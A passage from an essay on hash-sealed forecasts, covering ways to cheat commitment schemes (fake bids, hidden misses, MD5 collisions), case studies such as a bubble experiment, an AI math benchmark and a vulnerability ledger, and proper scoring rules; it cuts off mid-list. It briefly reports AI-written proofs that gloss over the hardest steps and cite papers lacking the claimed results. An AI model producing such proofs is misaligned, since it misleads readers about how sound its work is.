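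The public still has to trust Gracia that the record of seals and withdrawals is complete. The files that list them have public timestamps, so anyone can check when the files existed, but outsiders can read the files only under an agreement with Gracia, who has a financial interest in the company that sells the tool's lists.

### Seals that nobody opens

A ledger shows that a forecast is still sealed but not why, as with Quirrell's 2011 hash. The simplest rule is that forecasters promise an opening date, and any forecast still sealed after that date counts as a miss. Someone who seals sixty forecasts and has three hits then has a success rate of 5%, which is what guessing would give.

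If the forecasts are probabilities, one that is never opened should get the same score as one that was certain and wrong. Under any milder penalty, a forecaster who gave 99% to an event that never happened might score better by keeping the forecast sealed.

This works on readers who look at the whole ledger, but many people will hear only about the hit. A deposit that the forecaster loses by failing to open a seal on time would make hiding a miss expensive, even if nobody read the ledger. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) works out how such a penalty would affect a dishonest auctioneer.

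In some auctions, bidders publish commitments to their bids and then reveal them. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if that is higher. The auctioneer can cheat by inventing bidders. Suppose there is one real buyer, who is equally likely to value the item at 1 or 2, and the minimum price is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer to reveal. If the buyer bid 2, the auctioneer reveals the fake bid, and the buyer, who wins the tie, pays 2. If the buyer bid 1, the auctioneer conceals the fake bid, which then counts as zero, and sells the item for 1. The dishonest auctioneer earns 1.5 on average, so counting concealed bids as zero does not stop the cheating.

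Ferreira and Weinberg's solution is to make anyone who conceals a bid pay a fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer still earns 2 from a buyer who bid 2, but earns nothing from a buyer who bid 1. Concealing the fake bid brings in 1 and incurs a fine of 1, while revealing it makes the fake bidder the winner, so there is no sale. The auctioneer's average falls back to 1, the same as in an honest auction.

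Something similar can be worked out for forecasts. Let p be the chance that a guess comes true, V what a hit is worth to the forecaster, and D the deposit on each seal. A guesser gains V with probability p, and otherwise has to hide the miss and lose D. Guessing does not pay if

D > pV / (1 − p)

Sealing more guesses doesn't help, because each one adds at most p to the chance of a hit and costs (1 − p)D on average. If a hit on a 5% event is worth $100,000, the deposit must be more than $5,263. An honest forecaster gets this money back, but sealing twenty forecasts would tie up about $105,000, perhaps for years.

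Nobody knows V, and it could be enormous. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that for some distributions of the buyer's value, no fine is large enough. In their example, the chance that the buyer values the item at more than x is 1/x, and an honest auctioneer can expect to earn 1. A dishonest one submits n fake bids, the lowest at n² times the fine and each of the others at n² times the one below it. After seeing the real bid, the auctioneer reveals only the fake bids below it, or all of them if none are below it. The real bid so rarely beats even the lowest fake bid that expected fines are at most 1/n, but the rare sales bring in enough to make expected revenue at least n − 1/n. With twenty fake bids, the auctioneer expects at least 19.9 after fines.

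Most correct AI forecasts bring their authors very little, but a few could bring them a large investment fund or influence with a government. A deposit that an ordinary researcher can afford won't deter somebody who is hoping for such a reward.

It is also unclear who should receive a forfeited deposit. In the auction it goes to the winner, whom the fake bid was meant to overcharge, but a forecast has no obvious equivalent. A charity might work, but not one the forecaster would have supported anyway, since the fine would then be a donation. More seriously, a deposit rewards forecasters for opening their seals even when the contents are dangerous, so it should cover only the parts they expect to be safe to publish. Small deposits may still help deter casual cheating, but I don't expect them to replace the ledger.

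### Vague words and movable goalposts

Instead of sealing sixty forecasts, a forecaster can seal one that is vague enough to seem right whatever happens. For example, somebody will always think that "AI will transform chip design by 2028" came true. Readers can object to the wording of an ordinary forecast as soon as it is published, but they can't see the wording of a sealed one until the forecaster already knows the outcome.

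The forecaster should therefore seal a resolution rule along with the forecast, as Jane Doe did in the previous section, and publish the rule if that is safe. If it isn't, she could show the event and the rule to two discreet colleagues and ask them to judge a few invented outcomes. If they disagree, she should revise the rule.

Small changes to the rule for judging forecasts can greatly change how many succeed. In Gracia's protocol, a topic succeeds if the yearly number of papers on it triples within three years and reaches 100. Gracia tried nine variants that each changed one number in the rules for success and failure. Depending on the variant, 120 topics drawn at random from the tool's candidates would have produced between 11.3 and 33.3 successes on average. Someone who picked the rule after seeing the results could therefore nearly triple the count without any skill.

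A rule should also specify the data and when to read them. Gracia planned to judge five lists on 31 December 2028, but PubMed, the database of biomedical papers that supplies the counts, takes about three months to index a month's papers. Gracia now plans to count in early 2029. The change is harmless because Gracia announced it years before anyone could know the result. A forecaster who discovered the same problem in January 2029 could choose whichever count looked better.

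The sealed forecast must also include the base rate and the group of events it comes from. Of 120 topics drawn at random, an average of 1.8 would have succeeded if they came from everything Gracia tracked, and 26.7 if they came from the narrower group the tool chooses from. The same list of hits would therefore look about fifteen times as impressive against the first figure as against the second. Gracia uses the second to judge whether the tool chooses well among its own candidates.

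Jane Doe could compare her chip with all the engineering tasks that AI could not do in 2026, or only with those where AI already did most of the work. The two groups could have very different base rates, so she should choose one before she knows whether the chip works.

### One forecaster with many names

All these rules apply to a single ledger, so someone can cheat by keeping several. They could create 1,024 pseudonyms, give each a ledger with a different set of forecasts for the ten yes-or-no events, and obey every rule. One pseudonym will end up with all ten forecasts correct. Lumley described the same trick with several Twitter accounts.

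Deposits don't prevent this kind of cheating. In the auction, an auctioneer who reveals a fake bid can lose a sale. But a forecaster can open a wrong forecast made under a pseudonym, collect the deposit and abandon the pseudonym, whose reputation no longer matters. The forecaster loses only the use of the money while it is tied up.

A laboratory could get the same result without anyone lying. If thirty employees each predict a different event that has a 5% chance of happening, there is a 79% chance that at least one will be right, and the laboratory can then publicise only that person's forecast. To prevent this, an organisation should publish a list of its employees' ledgers before any of the results are known. Readers should give little weight to an impressive record from someone they first hear of after the event, even if the cryptography is sound. They should give most credit to forecasters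 they were already following, or who had at least attached their real names to their ledgers in advance.

### One hash for many documents

Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger prepared twelve different election predictions that all had the same MD5 hash. In a ledger, they would have looked like one entry with one forecast, and a timestamp would not have helped. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, they noted that a digital signature on one of the files was equally valid for the other eleven.

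They published ten of the files and held back two, hoping that one of those two would name the winner. Barack Obama won, and the file naming him was among the ten they had published.

A list of twelve names can miss the winner, but a forecaster can avoid that risk by writing the prediction after the event. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) describes an imaginary newspaper advertisement from early 2006 in which "Nostradamus" gives an MD5 hash, supposedly of the year's closing prices for all the stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In early 2007 he publishes a message that has that hash. The message begins with the exact prices and continues with pages of vague prophecies.

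The attack works because MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. Before publishing anything, the attacker builds a huge tree of blocks that lead from many different states to the same final hash. Once the prices are known, the attacker writes them into the file and tries filler blocks until the state matches one in the tree. The attacker then adds the blocks that lead from that state to the published hash, and disguises all the added blocks as the vague prophecies.

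SHA-256 also works block by block, but Kelsey and Kohno estimate that the attack would take 2^172 operations, against 2^87 for MD5. Making several documents in advance would take less computation, but is still far out of reach. SHA-256 mixes each block in 64 steps, and the best collision attack in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works on a version with only 38 and takes about 2^104 operations. Even so, readers should be suspicious of a precise prediction followed by pages of vague filler.

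### When opening would still do harm

The reasoning behind a forecast can remain dangerous after the predicted event happens. If an AI system designs a chip in 2028, Jane Doe's account of how to combine two training methods might still help a less careful developer catch up in 2029. She can keep the reasoning and the experiment sealed and open the rest of her hash tree, but she should state in her original ledger entry that she may do this. Otherwise, a forecaster could wait until a forecast fails and then claim that the reasoning is too dangerous to open.

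Some dangers are temporary. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies are withholding their methods while the internet moves to newer cryptography. Google Chrome, for instance, will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. A forecaster with this kind of secret could promise to reveal it once the vulnerable systems are out of use. The forecaster should name a condition that outsiders can check and a date on which they will have to explain any further delay.

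The hardest case is a forecast whose event is itself dangerous to reveal, because it names a capability that nobody else has thought of pursuing. A trusted reviewer could open the forecast privately and report whether it came true. Without a reviewer, readers should count it as a miss. If a forecaster has twenty sealed forecasts, with twelve hits, five misses and three too dangerous to open, the true success rate is between 60% and 75%, and readers should use 60%. This is unfair to honest forecasters, but dishonest ones would exploit a more generous rule. A forecaster who expects the problem can mark the forecast as unscored when sealing it, so that it counts as neither a hit nor a miss.

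Even a successful partial opening leaves the hidden reasoning unproved, because the hash would look equally convincing whether the sealed file contained a careful argument or none. Gracia's tool raises a similar problem, since its workings are a trade secret. If its sealed lists do well, the public will learn that it picks growing topics but not why. Outsiders can't even reproduce the verdicts exactly, because the tool's secret specification also covers how to count the papers. A forecaster can keep the reasoning secret but should not hide anything readers need to apply the resolution rule.

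A correct forecast is still some evidence that the hidden reasoning is sound. The listener in the first section was 25% confident that it was, and gave the event a 70% chance if the reasoning was sound and a 20% chance if it wasn't. If the event happens, the Bayes factor is 70/20 = 3.5, and the listener's confidence in the reasoning rises to 54%. If it doesn't happen, confidence falls to 11%. But if the listener had given the event a 60% chance even without sound reasoning, a correct forecast would raise confidence only to 28%.

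In the first case, three correct forecasts from the same argument would raise the probability from 25% to 93% if each were independent evidence, but they rarely are. If all three came true because AI progressed quickly in general, anyone who expected fast progress would have got them right, even without a secret argument.

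## What sealed forecasts have shown in practice

### Bubbles, judged by the people who predicted them

In November 2009 Didier Sornette, a physicist turned finance professor at ETH Zurich, began sealing forecasts about financial bubbles. He thought he could recognise a bubble while prices were still rising and say roughly when it would end, which he complained most economists assumed was impossible. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) gave two reasons for keeping the forecasts secret until their dates had passed. Public warnings about particular markets could raise problems of liability, ethics and speculation. Opening a whole batch at once, hits and misses together, could also answer the suspicion that the researchers were picking out their successes.

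The group kept a fairly good record of its forecasts. It wrote each one as a PDF, hashed it, and listed the hashes in a paper on arXiv, a public server that dates every version and keeps the old ones. Each new version repeated the earlier hashes, and the group announced in advance when it would reveal the forecasts. The first version had only MD5 hashes, although Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger had made twelve PDFs with the same MD5 hash two years earlier. The group added SHA-256 and SHA-512 hashes four days later.

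They hid the predictions but not the reasoning, which was a published formula that they fitted to thousands of price histories:

ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ)

P is the price, t is time, and t_c is the date when the bubble is most likely to end. The term with B makes the growth rate keep rising as t_c approaches, and the cosine adds swings that get shorter. A computer adjusts t_c and the other six numbers until the curve fits. The group fitted the curve to many stretches of each price history, and to artificial histories with similar noise, to get a range of possible end dates. They then gave one window with a 60% chance of containing the end and a wider one with a 90% chance.

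A formula with seven adjustable numbers can fit a lot of past prices, so only future prices could test it properly. Sornette and his colleagues knew this, and wrote that researchers in the field kept tweaking their procedures until the predicted events became "moving targets".

Sornette and colleagues opened the first four forecasts on 3 May 2010. ETH's press release, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), reported three turning points inside the forecast windows (Brazilian shares, gold and cotton) and one shortly before its window (European corporate bonds). The researchers were more cautious in their paper. Cotton fell 12% inside its window, but it had fallen about as far several times in the previous year and soon recovered. They concluded that cotton was still in a bubble and that the forecast could count as a partial success or a failure.

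The other results also depend on how a hit is defined. Brazilian shares stopped rising inside the window, but their biggest fall, of 11%, came about two weeks after it closed. The bond index never fell by more than 0.7%, though its growth slowed from 20% a year to 9.1%. The group was right about Brazil and gold if a hit means a lasting change in the trend, and about gold and cotton if it means a fall of at least 10% that starts inside the window.

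A resolution rule would have settled this, but the group hadn't written one. They admitted they would have liked to define success in advance, and they also left open how often forecasts would succeed by chance alone. After the forecasts had run, they developed a new "bubble index" and found that it would have stopped them from choosing the bond index. That is a sensible way to improve the method, but the original forecast still counts as a miss.

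Sornette told reporters that if his group could prove it was right, "the textbooks will have to be rewritten". Silvio Borner, an economist at the University of Basel, thought this went too far. In Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* (2010), he agreed that the traditional view of markets had failed in the financial crisis, but said that anyone who could really predict bubbles should stop being a professor and become the richest man in the world. He said timing was crucial, because someone who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything.

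The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) listed seven bubbles as of 12 May 2010 and gave end dates for four of them: palladium, platinum, the NASDAQ share index and American property shares. But the group sealed these forecasts late, uploading the hash to arXiv on 31 May, after all four of the 90% windows had opened. In November the group named the assets on arXiv but put its analysis of the results on its own website. The permanent copy therefore lacks the analysis that someone checking the record years later would want.

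The third round was much bigger. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, claimed that 27 assets were in bubbles and gave end dates for 25 of them. They opened the list in May 2011 and scored each forecast 1, 0 or −1, calling the scores "somewhat subjective". Of the 27 bubble claims, 24 scored 1. At least 15 of the 25 end dates also scored 1, and at least three scored −1.

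The 15 hits out of 25 are closer to one successful forecast of a general fall in prices than to 15 separate successes. At least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data the group used, and at least 13 of the 15 hits were among them. The sharpest forecast gave cotton a 60% chance of turning on 12 or 13 November, and Woodard and colleagues scored it 1. But they had uploaded the hash only on the 12th, when prices may already have been falling.

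Other researchers criticised the formula itself. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, replied that several of the problems came from how quickly the literature on it was changing. That may be fair, but such rapid change is also a good reason to seal forecasts, since people who keep revising a method can always say that the latest version would have got the last forecast right.

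The group kept its main promise by opening all three batches of forecasts, including those that had gone badly, within two days of the announced dates. But the forecasters judged their own forecasts each time, and they chose how to measure success after they had seen the prices.

### Research topics, with the rules fixed first

Gracia's six sealed lists of growing research topics avoid most of these faults, because Gracia fixed the rules for judging them before anyone could know the outcome. For the two newest lists, Gracia sealed both the topics and the whole pool of candidates the tool chose them from, so nobody can later shrink or enlarge the pool to make random choice look worse. Gracia has promised to publish the results expected from random choice along with the verdicts, but treats the pool itself as a trade secret, so most readers will have to trust its calculation of those results.

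In tests on past data, Gracia's tool picked 85 successes out of 120 in its lists for 2017 to 2022, while random choice from the same candidates would have picked 26.7 on average. The tool picked 3 topics that shrank by 30% or more, against an average of 15.1 for random choice. However, Gracia developed the tool over months while knowing these outcomes, and says the results prove nothing about the future.

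If the tool keeps up this rate, a sealed list of twenty topics should contain about fourteen successes, while a random list would contain about four and a half. If topics grew or shrank independently, a random list would have ten or more successes only about 0.6% of the time, so even one list could be strong evidence. But topics often move together, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a random list is more likely to do this well than that figure suggests.

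Gracia also wrote down in advance how to read each possible result. If the lists match the earlier rate, the test on past data was not too optimistic. If they beat chance by a smaller margin than before, that test was too optimistic. If they don't beat chance at all, Gracia will report publicly that the earlier success was an artefact of working backwards.

The main weakness is again a late seal. The first five lists use information up to 30 June 2025, but Gracia sealed them in September and October 2026, when all research published in 2025 was already available. Gracia says that the programs read nothing dated after June 2025. Outsiders can't confirm this because the programs are secret, and it is easy to include later data by mistake. Gracia discovered that an earlier check of one version had done so, judging topics from 2021 with data that already showed the decline of COVID-19 research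 in 2023 to 2025. Gracia had already sealed the second list using that version and left it unchanged.

Only the fifth and sixth lists use exactly the version that did so well on past data. The sixth is the better test, with about three months between the information it uses and its sealing. Gracia will judge the first five lists in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. Until then, the lists show that a company can seal forecasts carefully while hiding its method, but not that the forecasts are accurate.

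In a September 2026 survey, Gracia found no company or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics. Gracia found one such evaluation in academic work, in which 27% of the predicted topics succeeded, against a base rate of 13.5%.

### How often scientists stick to a registered plan

Gracia keeps a public register of corrections and departures from the rules, with 26 entries. One entry records that Gracia promised to print the results for longer lists of sixty topics, then withheld them because they might help someone reconstruct the tool. Forecasters who hide their reasoning will face the same conflict between promising to publish and keeping a secret, and recording a broken promise is much better than staying silent about it.

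Scientists have more experience with such promises than forecasters do. Many preregister their studies, which means filing a plan before they see the data. The plan usually covers what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Preregistration raises the same two problems as sealed forecasting, although the plans are not forecasts and often aren't secret. People may depart from what they fixed in advance, and they may not publish a disappointing result.

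Researchers very often depart from the plans they register. Aline Claesen and colleagues, in *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), checked 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal against their plans and found that 25 departed from them. The researchers disclosed every change in one of those 25 studies and none in nine. In medicine, Ben Goldacre and colleagues, in *COMPare* (2019), compared 67 clinical trials in five top journals with their registered plans and found that 58 needed a correction. On average, researchers had added more than five outcomes per trial without saying so. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

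Many of these changes were probably harmless, and some may have improved the studies. But a reader who sees "preregistered" assumes that somebody has compared the paper with the plan, and usually nobody has. A hash has the same problem, since it lets people check a forecast but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

The best evidence about missing results comes from antidepressants, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own list of the trials that companies ran. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared this list with the medical journals in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as the FDA had judged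 them. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, compared with 38 of all 74 (51%) in the FDA's judgment.

This is selective opening on a large scale, and Turner's team could measure it only because a regulator held a complete list of trials. An unopened forecast is more suspicious than an unpublished trial, because opening a forecast takes minutes, while writing up a trial takes months and some results go missing because nobody finds the time. But no regulator makes forecasters register their predictions, and a ledger lists only the forecasts its owner decided to enter.

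### Proofs that mathematicians hid from AI

Another group, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), used sealing to test what AI systems could do. In *First Proof*, they published ten questions from their own research in mathematics. They had already solved all ten, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had never put the answers on the internet or mentioned them in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions.

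The mathematicians sealed the answers because AI systems are good at searching the literature, not because the answers were dangerous. Finding a proof online would not show that a system could produce one. Keeping the questions from leaking was also difficult. The group had tried some of them on commercial AI systems beforehand, and although it turned off the option to share data for training, Google still kept such conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

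Sealing dealt with copying, but it couldn't show whether an AI system's proof was correct or whether a person had helped. In the first round, anyone could take part, participants ran their own systems, and there was no formal grading. Abouzaid and colleagues said the questions were not yet a benchmark.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) changed almost everything about the judging for the next round. *First Proof Second Batch* describes how they ran four systems themselves, removed the names from the solutions, and had two or three experts referee each one, with about thirty referees in all. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems, and one proof took a new approach that impressed the referees. The referees also noticed that the systems tended to treat routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the result they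 needed, so a casual reader could easily have accepted such a proof.

First Proof (2026) announced that by October the best system had solved nine of ten new problems. Each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems tested, but the system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system had one attempt at each problem and no further interaction.

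First Proof's rounds would be a good way to resolve forecasts, although First Proof made none itself. Suppose a forecaster had sealed a claim in June that a public AI system would solve nine of ten problems by the end of the year. The forecaster would have had no influence over the problems or the grading, and thirty experts who had never heard of the forecast would in effect have decided whether it came true. The ETH group had no comparable independent check. Such a check is expensive, though, and works only for capabilities that somebody else already wants to test.

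### Software flaws too dangerous to describe

Anthropic's ledger of software flaws is the closest thing to a sealed case for an AI capability. The company uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability they find is evidence of what the models can do, but publishing it before there is a fix would help attackers. Anthropic (2026) therefore lists on its disclosure dashboard a SHA-3-512 hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

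Anthropic reveals each finding in stages. At first the ledger lists only the hash and a commitment date. After telling the maintainers, Anthropic adds the report's status, the date of discovery and severity ratings. When the maintainers' deadline for a fix passes, it normally names the software and the type of flaw, and publishes the complete file so that anyone can recompute the hash.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the file's contents. The file has no salt, but it contains a detailed technical description and a hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw, and nobody could guess those exactly.

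The rules for corrections are mostly good. Anthropic never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash and date stay in the ledger, crossed out. If two entries describe the same flaw, Anthropic marks one as a duplicate and discloses the flaw under the other. In November it found so many duplicates that three of its published totals were lower than in October, which suggests it wasn't only trying to publish impressive numbers.

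Readers still can't learn why Anthropic withdrew an entry that it never revealed. The reason might have been a harmless edit, which gives the file a new hash, or an embarrassing false alarm. The ledger also doesn't cover everything the models suggested. They produced 37,966 candidate flaws, about five times the number of entries. To its credit, Anthropic publishes that total, but someone who looked only at the ledger would overestimate how often the models are right.

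The dates are the weakest part of the ledger. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Suppose another researcher publishes a flaw on 10 October, and a week later a hash for the same flaw appears in the ledger with the date 1 October. The hash can't show who found the flaw first. Outsiders could compare saved copies of the page to see when the hash appeared, but an OpenTimestamps proof for each update would be much more reliable evidence.

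The dates matter less for the main claim, that the models can find real flaws, because six security firms hired by Anthropic have tried to reproduce many of the findings. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Critics had complained in April 2026 that Anthropic's claims rested on just 198 manual reviews, and the 32-fold increase since then answers their complaint about the number of reviews.

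The 94.2% figure doesn't show how good the models are overall. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, so the figure may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates the firms haven't reviewed. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, it sent 3,225 to the maintainers without the firms' check.

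The maintainers are more convincing judges because they don't work for Anthropic and have little reason to fix code that isn't flawed. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of the reported flaws (about 12%). Anthropic also considers fixes a more reliable measure than the firms' confirmations, though a slow one. Sceptics who don't trust the totals can pick a published flaw, such as one in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, and check the hash, description and repair themselves.

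A forecaster who hides their reasoning can use the same stages and permanent record of withdrawals, but will struggle to find judges as good as software maintainers. A software flaw stops being very dangerous once people have installed the fix, and the fix shows that the flaw was real. An argument about how to build AGI sooner has no equivalent of a fix and no maintainer to confirm it.

### How little of this concerns AI forecasts

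None of these groups sealed a prediction about AI. The ETH group and Gracia predicted markets and scientific fields, while First Proof and Anthropic sealed things they already knew. None of them has sealed the reasoning behind a forecast and opened it after the event, either. The ETH group's reasoning was public from the start, and Gracia plans to keep the tool secret even after the verdicts. So there is decent evidence that people can keep a ledger and open it on time, but almost no evidence about whether sealed arguments for AI forecasts withstand scrutiny once opened.

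Sealing caused few problems in any of the four cases, apart from late or unreliable dates. Most of the difficulties were in judging the forecasts, and the results were more convincing when someone other than the forecaster judged them. AI forecasters could arrange outside judging now by naming an outside test in the resolution rule, though they would still have to wait for the results.

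## How scoring rules turn a record of forecasts into evidence of skill

Jane Doe gave her chip a 60% chance of working in 2028. We can't learn much from that one outcome about whether 60% was a good estimate, because she allowed for both success and failure. A long list of stated probabilities and outcomes is far more informative, and anyone can grade it without seeing the reasoning behind the forecasts.

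### Grades that reward honest probabilities

Grading forecasters the obvious way, by giving them points equal to the probability they put on whatever happened, rewards them for exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for forecasting 70%, and 0.7 points for forecasting 100%.

Weather forecasters knew the problem well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes led them to start "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out what will score well than what the weather will do. He proposed a different grade, which forecasters now call the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is

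(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version also added the penalty for the "no" side, so it ran from 0 to 2.)

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q but states p. Writing X for the unknown outcome, the expected penalty is

E[(p − X)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

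The forecaster's answer does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero if the forecaster states q and positive otherwise, so the honest answer has the lowest expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest answer has a better expected score than any other. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

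The other common grade is the logarithmic score, ln p(outcome), the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Someone who believes q but states p changes their expected score by

q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Since ln y is never more than y − 1, this is at most (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, so lying can't raise the expected score here either.

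According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score. Researchers disagree about whether a high score should be good or bad, so readers need to know which convention was used before they can interpret a forecaster's score.

The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. As *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains, the Brier score depends on the absolute gap between two probabilities and the log score on the relative gap. For a dangerous AI capability that most people consider very unlikely, the relative gap matters more, because a government might prepare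 for a 1% risk and ignore one of 0.01%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. A ledger that treats every unopened forecast as certain and wrong would also produce scores of minus infinity. The simplest fix is to allow only probabilities between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%, so that the worst possible score on any forecast is −6.9.

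Forecasters should also name their scoring rule in advance. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters in different orders, so someone who chooses the rule afterwards can choose one that favors a particular forecaster. Du recommends always including the log score.

### From scores to a Bayes factor

Suppose Alice and Bob forecast the same n independent questions. Let a₁ be the probability that Alice gave to the actual outcome of the first question, b₁ the probability that Bob gave to it, and so on. If Alice's probabilities are correct, the chance of getting exactly this set of outcomes was a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ. If Bob's are correct, it was b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ. The Bayes factor in Alice's favour is her product divided by his, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

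ln(Bayes factor) = (ln a₁ + … + ln aₙ) − (ln b₁ + … + ln bₙ)

That is Alice's total log score minus Bob's. Statisticians have long known this identity, and Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, start from it to compare statistical models.

Now suppose the events happen 70% of the time, Alice always says 70%, and Bob always says 50%. Alice gains ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 on Bob whenever an event happens and loses ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.511 whenever one doesn't. Her average gain per question is

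0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082

A Bayes factor of 100 requires a total gain of ln 100 = 4.605, which takes about 56 questions. If the events happen 60% of the time and Alice says 60%, her average gain per question falls to 0.0201 and she needs about 229 questions.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot. In the 70% case, the Bayes factor will have reached 100 after 56 questions slightly less than half the time, and Bob will be ahead about one time in twenty. Alice would need about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of reaching 100.

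A Bayes factor also only compares two forecasters. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine a place where a fair coin decides each day whether it rains. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and another always gives 10%. Both are wrong, but within ten days the Bayes factor will typically favor the first by a factor of 100. A cleverer comparison couldn't fix this. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that any comparison test meeting three modest conditions, including that it ignores the forecasters' names, must be essentially the same as the Bayes factor.

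So it matters whom the forecaster beats. Beating Bob, who says 50% to everything, gives a listener no evidence about a secret argument. A better opponent is the best public forecast available at the same moment, such as the price on a busy prediction market. Even then, a factor of 100 would raise a listener's belief in the hidden reasoning from 25% to 97% only if the record were 100 times as likely with sound hidden reasoning as without it. Someone with no secret could build the same record by reading public test results before the market price reflects them.

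### Why good calibration proves little

Forecasters often advertise their calibration, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable but easy to achieve. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate it from the rest of the Brier score.

Take N forecasts and group them by the stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts, all stating pₖ, and a fraction oₖ of its events happened. Write ō for the fraction of all N events that happened. Then the average Brier score is

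ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

The proof uses the same algebra as before. Within a group, the average penalty is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), and averaging oₖ(1 − oₖ) over groups gives the first term minus the last.

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the events. The second, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a low number is good. The last, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates events that are likely to happen from events that aren't. Here is how it works for three invented forecasters facing the same questions, half of which come true:

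| What the forecaster says | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for half the questions, of which 90% come true, and 10% for the rest, of which 10% do | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 70% and 30% for those same two halves | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is useless despite being perfectly calibrated. The one who says 70% and 30% is much more helpful, because a reader who notices the poor calibration can correct for it by reading "70%" as "90%". More generally, Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can repair reliability afterwards but can't improve resolution. In a series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's own article, it rained only about half the time when the forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more. Anyone using those forecasts could have lowered the high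 ones, but no adjustment would have helped if it had rained equally often whatever the forecasters said.

This matters for hidden reasoning because a forecaster who relies on it is claiming to be better informed than everyone else. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores split up similarly, and that being better informed improves the resolution part. If the secret argument is good, it should therefore give the forecaster better resolution than public information allows. Good calibration shows only that the forecaster knows how often such events happen, and some strategies let even a forecaster who knows nothing achieve it.

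### How many questions it takes to beat a market

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a system for testing AI forecasting programs against the prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. It combines scoring with the commitments that sealed forecasts use:

1. A program running on a public blockchain, called a smart contract, lists about seven yes-or-no markets. Every participant gets the same list.
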